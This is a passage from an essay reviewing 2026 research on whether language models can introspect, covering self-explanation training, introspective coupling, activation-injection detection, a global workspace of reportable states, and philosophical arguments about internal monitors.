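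Singh and colleagues regard an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained two OpenAI models to choose between products such as flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences followed five random weights, which the models never saw. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their answers correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training produced correlations near zero, so common sense about what buyers want doesn't explain the result. But the models may have stored facts such as "this person cares most about price" during training, then recalled them without observing any decision.

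### Training a model to explain itself

If models mostly cannot put their internal states into words, researchers can try to train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain a model's computations, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. They compared explainers that were copies of the model under study with explainers that were different models.

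They used three tasks. The explainer had to:

- describe what kind of text activates a given feature
- predict how an answer would change if the researchers replaced one activation, for example by swapping part of the processing of "Paris is the capital of" for the corresponding part with "Rome"
- predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

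In the first task, the explainer received the feature's vector as if it were a word in the prompt. If its layers were of a different size from those of the model under study, a set of learned weights first translated the vector. The researchers then also tested it on whole activations, which it hadn't trained on. These are some of the scores for explaining Llama-3.1-8B, out of 100:

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
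|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation starting from random weights | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |

A program that found the most similar feature in the training data and copied its description scored 58.5 on features, so the trained explainers had learned more than a list of descriptions. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

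Qwen3-8B was the model under study in the other tasks. It correctly predicted the exact effect of replacing an activation 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. When predicting the effect of removing a hint, Qwen was right 83.4 per cent of the time and Llama 58.1 per cent. Before training, Qwen scored only 5.0 and 8.9 per cent on the two tasks.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. Singh and colleagues reply that the architecture explains why a model has an advantage over other models in explaining itself. A model computes with activations in its own format, and any other model has to translate them first. Being able to read its own activations more easily doesn't mean a model has access to the process that produced them.

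The table supports this reply. The previous version of Llama explained the new version's features as well as the new version did. Pre-training the translation also helped the 70-billion-weight model a great deal. Having similar activations helps an explainer here, and it doesn't seem to matter whose they are. In any case, the explainer was a trained copy working on a vector from a frozen original, so it was not reporting a state it was in at the time.

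But shared format can't explain the 25-point lead in the hint task, where the explainer received only text and had nothing to translate. A likelier explanation is that Qwen simulates itself. It can predict how it would answer without the hint partly by working out that answer in the usual way, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples. We do something similar when we imagine hearing a joke to judge whether we would find it funny. Simulation gives Qwen an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't require Qwen to represent any of its own states. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

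### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself creates a further problem, because the training can change its behaviour. The explanations it has learned may then describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging it from changing that behaviour:

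loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The training examples taught it to say that removing the hint would change its answer, which is now false. In cases like this, where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63 per cent for refusals.

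The effect persisted even when every explanation came from a Llama model that agreed with the original Qwen on only 53 per cent of examples, although Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent. It disappeared when λ was 0 and the behaviour could change freely, presumably because the training explanations then matched the model's current behaviour too rarely for it to learn the connection. In a direct test of this idea, the effect appeared when at least 70 per cent of the explanations were true of the model at each point in training.

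Guo and colleagues also looked for a connection between answers and explanations inside the network by copying activations from one question to another. The copies that changed the answer most also tended to change the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at 0.

This is strong evidence of grounding, the condition that the account of carrying the 1 didn't meet. The explanations also followed changes that came from other training given at the same time, so a company could use such training to learn about unplanned changes in a model. The result is weaker evidence of a metacognitive representation. Each request for an explanation contained the original question, and the researchers changed the activations for that shared text, so a model that simulated its own answer would produce the same correlation. Guo and colleagues do not claim that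 their models have metacognitive awareness.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

Researchers could test whether a model's lead over an outside model comes only from format by removing the difference in format. They would choose an outside model of similar ability and train a translation of the first model's activations until the outside model could use them as well as the first model does, for instance to predict the next word. Then they would train both models on the same explanations. If the lead disappeared, it came from the format. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes a simpler version, in which researchers train a different model to predict the first model's reports.

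Even if the lead survived, simulation could still explain it. The questions should therefore be about something the model can't work out by processing the prompt again, such as which of several concepts a researcher has chosen at random and injected.

Even then, the model might be responding to a side effect. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain overall size. Injections usually make activations larger, so the rule would often be right. They suggest trials in which size and intervention come apart:

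| Trial | Size detector reports an injection | Detector of injections reports one |
|---|---|---|
| No injection, ordinary size | no | no |
| No injection, large size | yes | no |
| Injection, ordinary size | no | yes |
| Injection, large size | yes | yes |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish the detectors. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which provides some relevant evidence. Opus 4.1 reported these in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The model therefore can't be relying on size alone, though it could be relying on some other side effect.

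The remaining question is whether the report comes from a separate monitoring process or from the ordinary processing of the task. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a process that researchers can separate from that ordinary processing, while *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether deciding and reporting share computational structure. These demands are compatible, though they seem opposed, because a report must share something with the decision to be grounded in it, but would be mere simulation if it added nothing to the decision. The decisive result would be finding a component that takes its input from the decision process and is necessary for true reports, but that researchers can disable without affecting the decision.

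*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a candidate mechanism with a "gate" that influences whether a model reports an intervention and a "router" that influences which position in the text it names. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* adds that the components responsible for detecting anomalies also help report signals that arise in the model itself. If that holds up, the mechanism doesn't respond only to tampering.

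### A workspace for reportable states

A model could have mechanisms for reporting its internal states and still be able to report very few of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which of its internal states Claude can report. They drew on a theory of consciousness in which a small set of the brain's representations is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic.

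The Jacobian lens is a tool that finds what a model's activations are "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It measures how a small change in an activation affects the words the model produces later, averaged over many contexts. In an invented example, moving the activations by 0.1 in some direction raises the later score for "France" by 0.03 in one text and 0.05 in another. The average effect is 0.04, or 0.4 per unit, and the lens links the direction to "France" even in a text where the model never writes the word. Averaging matters because a direction that promoted "France" in just one sentence might have nothing to do with France elsewhere.

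The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports that it lies in a band of intermediate layers. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost much of its ability to reason in several steps.

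If this is right, it may help explain why Claude described the school method of addition. The two routes it used to reach 95 could have run outside the workspace, in which case Claude would have had no information about them to report. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by looking for the rough total in the J-space while a model adds.

The J-space doesn't by itself satisfy Lindsey's last condition. A state that makes the model likely to say "France" is about France, but a metacognitive representation would have to be about the model's own thought of France. The J-space shows which contents a report could use, but not that anything registers them as the model's own. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

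### Does a monitor need another monitor?

A network can use the J-space state for "France" without a homunculus, an inner observer that watches and understands everything. The circuits that look up capitals and currencies each use that state for one purpose. Bernard Baars, who developed the workspace theory, called one of his articles "In the theatre of consciousness", and in that metaphor these circuits are the audience.

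A monitor in its simplest form needs no intelligence, though it seems more suspicious because its job is to observe the network's own states. It is the kind of part that Dennett's division of the homunculus ends in. The size detector only has to square the units' values, add the squares, take the square root and compare the result with a threshold. With two units at (3, 4), the size is √(9 + 16) = 5. Injecting another (3, 4) takes them to (6, 8), with a size of 10, so a detector with a threshold of 7 turns on.

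Singh and colleagues don't count such a detector as introspection, since it differs in no important way from a unit that detects hooves. They cite William Ramsey's argument that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, but we gain little by adding that it represents the temperature. This suggests a dilemma, because a simple monitor doesn't introspect, and one that represents the network's states as states must apparently understand them, which reintroduces the homunculus.

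The second half of the dilemma is mistaken. On Haugeland's account, an internal state represents something by standing in for it and guiding what the system does, with no inner reader. A state can represent something inside the system in the same way. Suppose a unit activates whenever two lines of processing support different answers, whatever the subject, and later units respond by lowering the model's stated confidence or making it check its work. The unit's activity stands in for a conflict in the network's own processing, and the later units don't need a concept of conflict to use it. Singh and colleagues say that evidence of a true monitor would be stronger if a unit responded to all the relevant cases and the network used its activity in this way.

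A monitor can also have a much narrower job than the network. Lindsey thinks his experiment calls for an explanation of how the model detects an injection, not how it names the concept. Once the model has answered yes, the injected vector will push its next words towards constellations anyway, so the monitor doesn't have to represent what a constellation is. This also helps explain how a model can detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. Lindsey suggests that a simple monitor could be a single layer in which each unit measures how far the activations depart from normal in one direction, but that the real mechanism must be more complicated because what is normal depends on the prompt.

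A monitor can do its job whether or not any other part reports on it, just as Ryle's wit can make good jokes without a theory of humour. A regress would begin only if no state could have any effect until another state had registered it. A network with one level of monitoring would be unable to report how it had detected an injection. Opus 4.1 may be in this position. It described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments.

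The homunculus objection would apply again if someone claimed that a network's states mean something only because a monitor reads them. Lindsey's failed trials count against that claim. When he injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, it still wrote about the ocean, so the state affected the output without a monitor that could report it.
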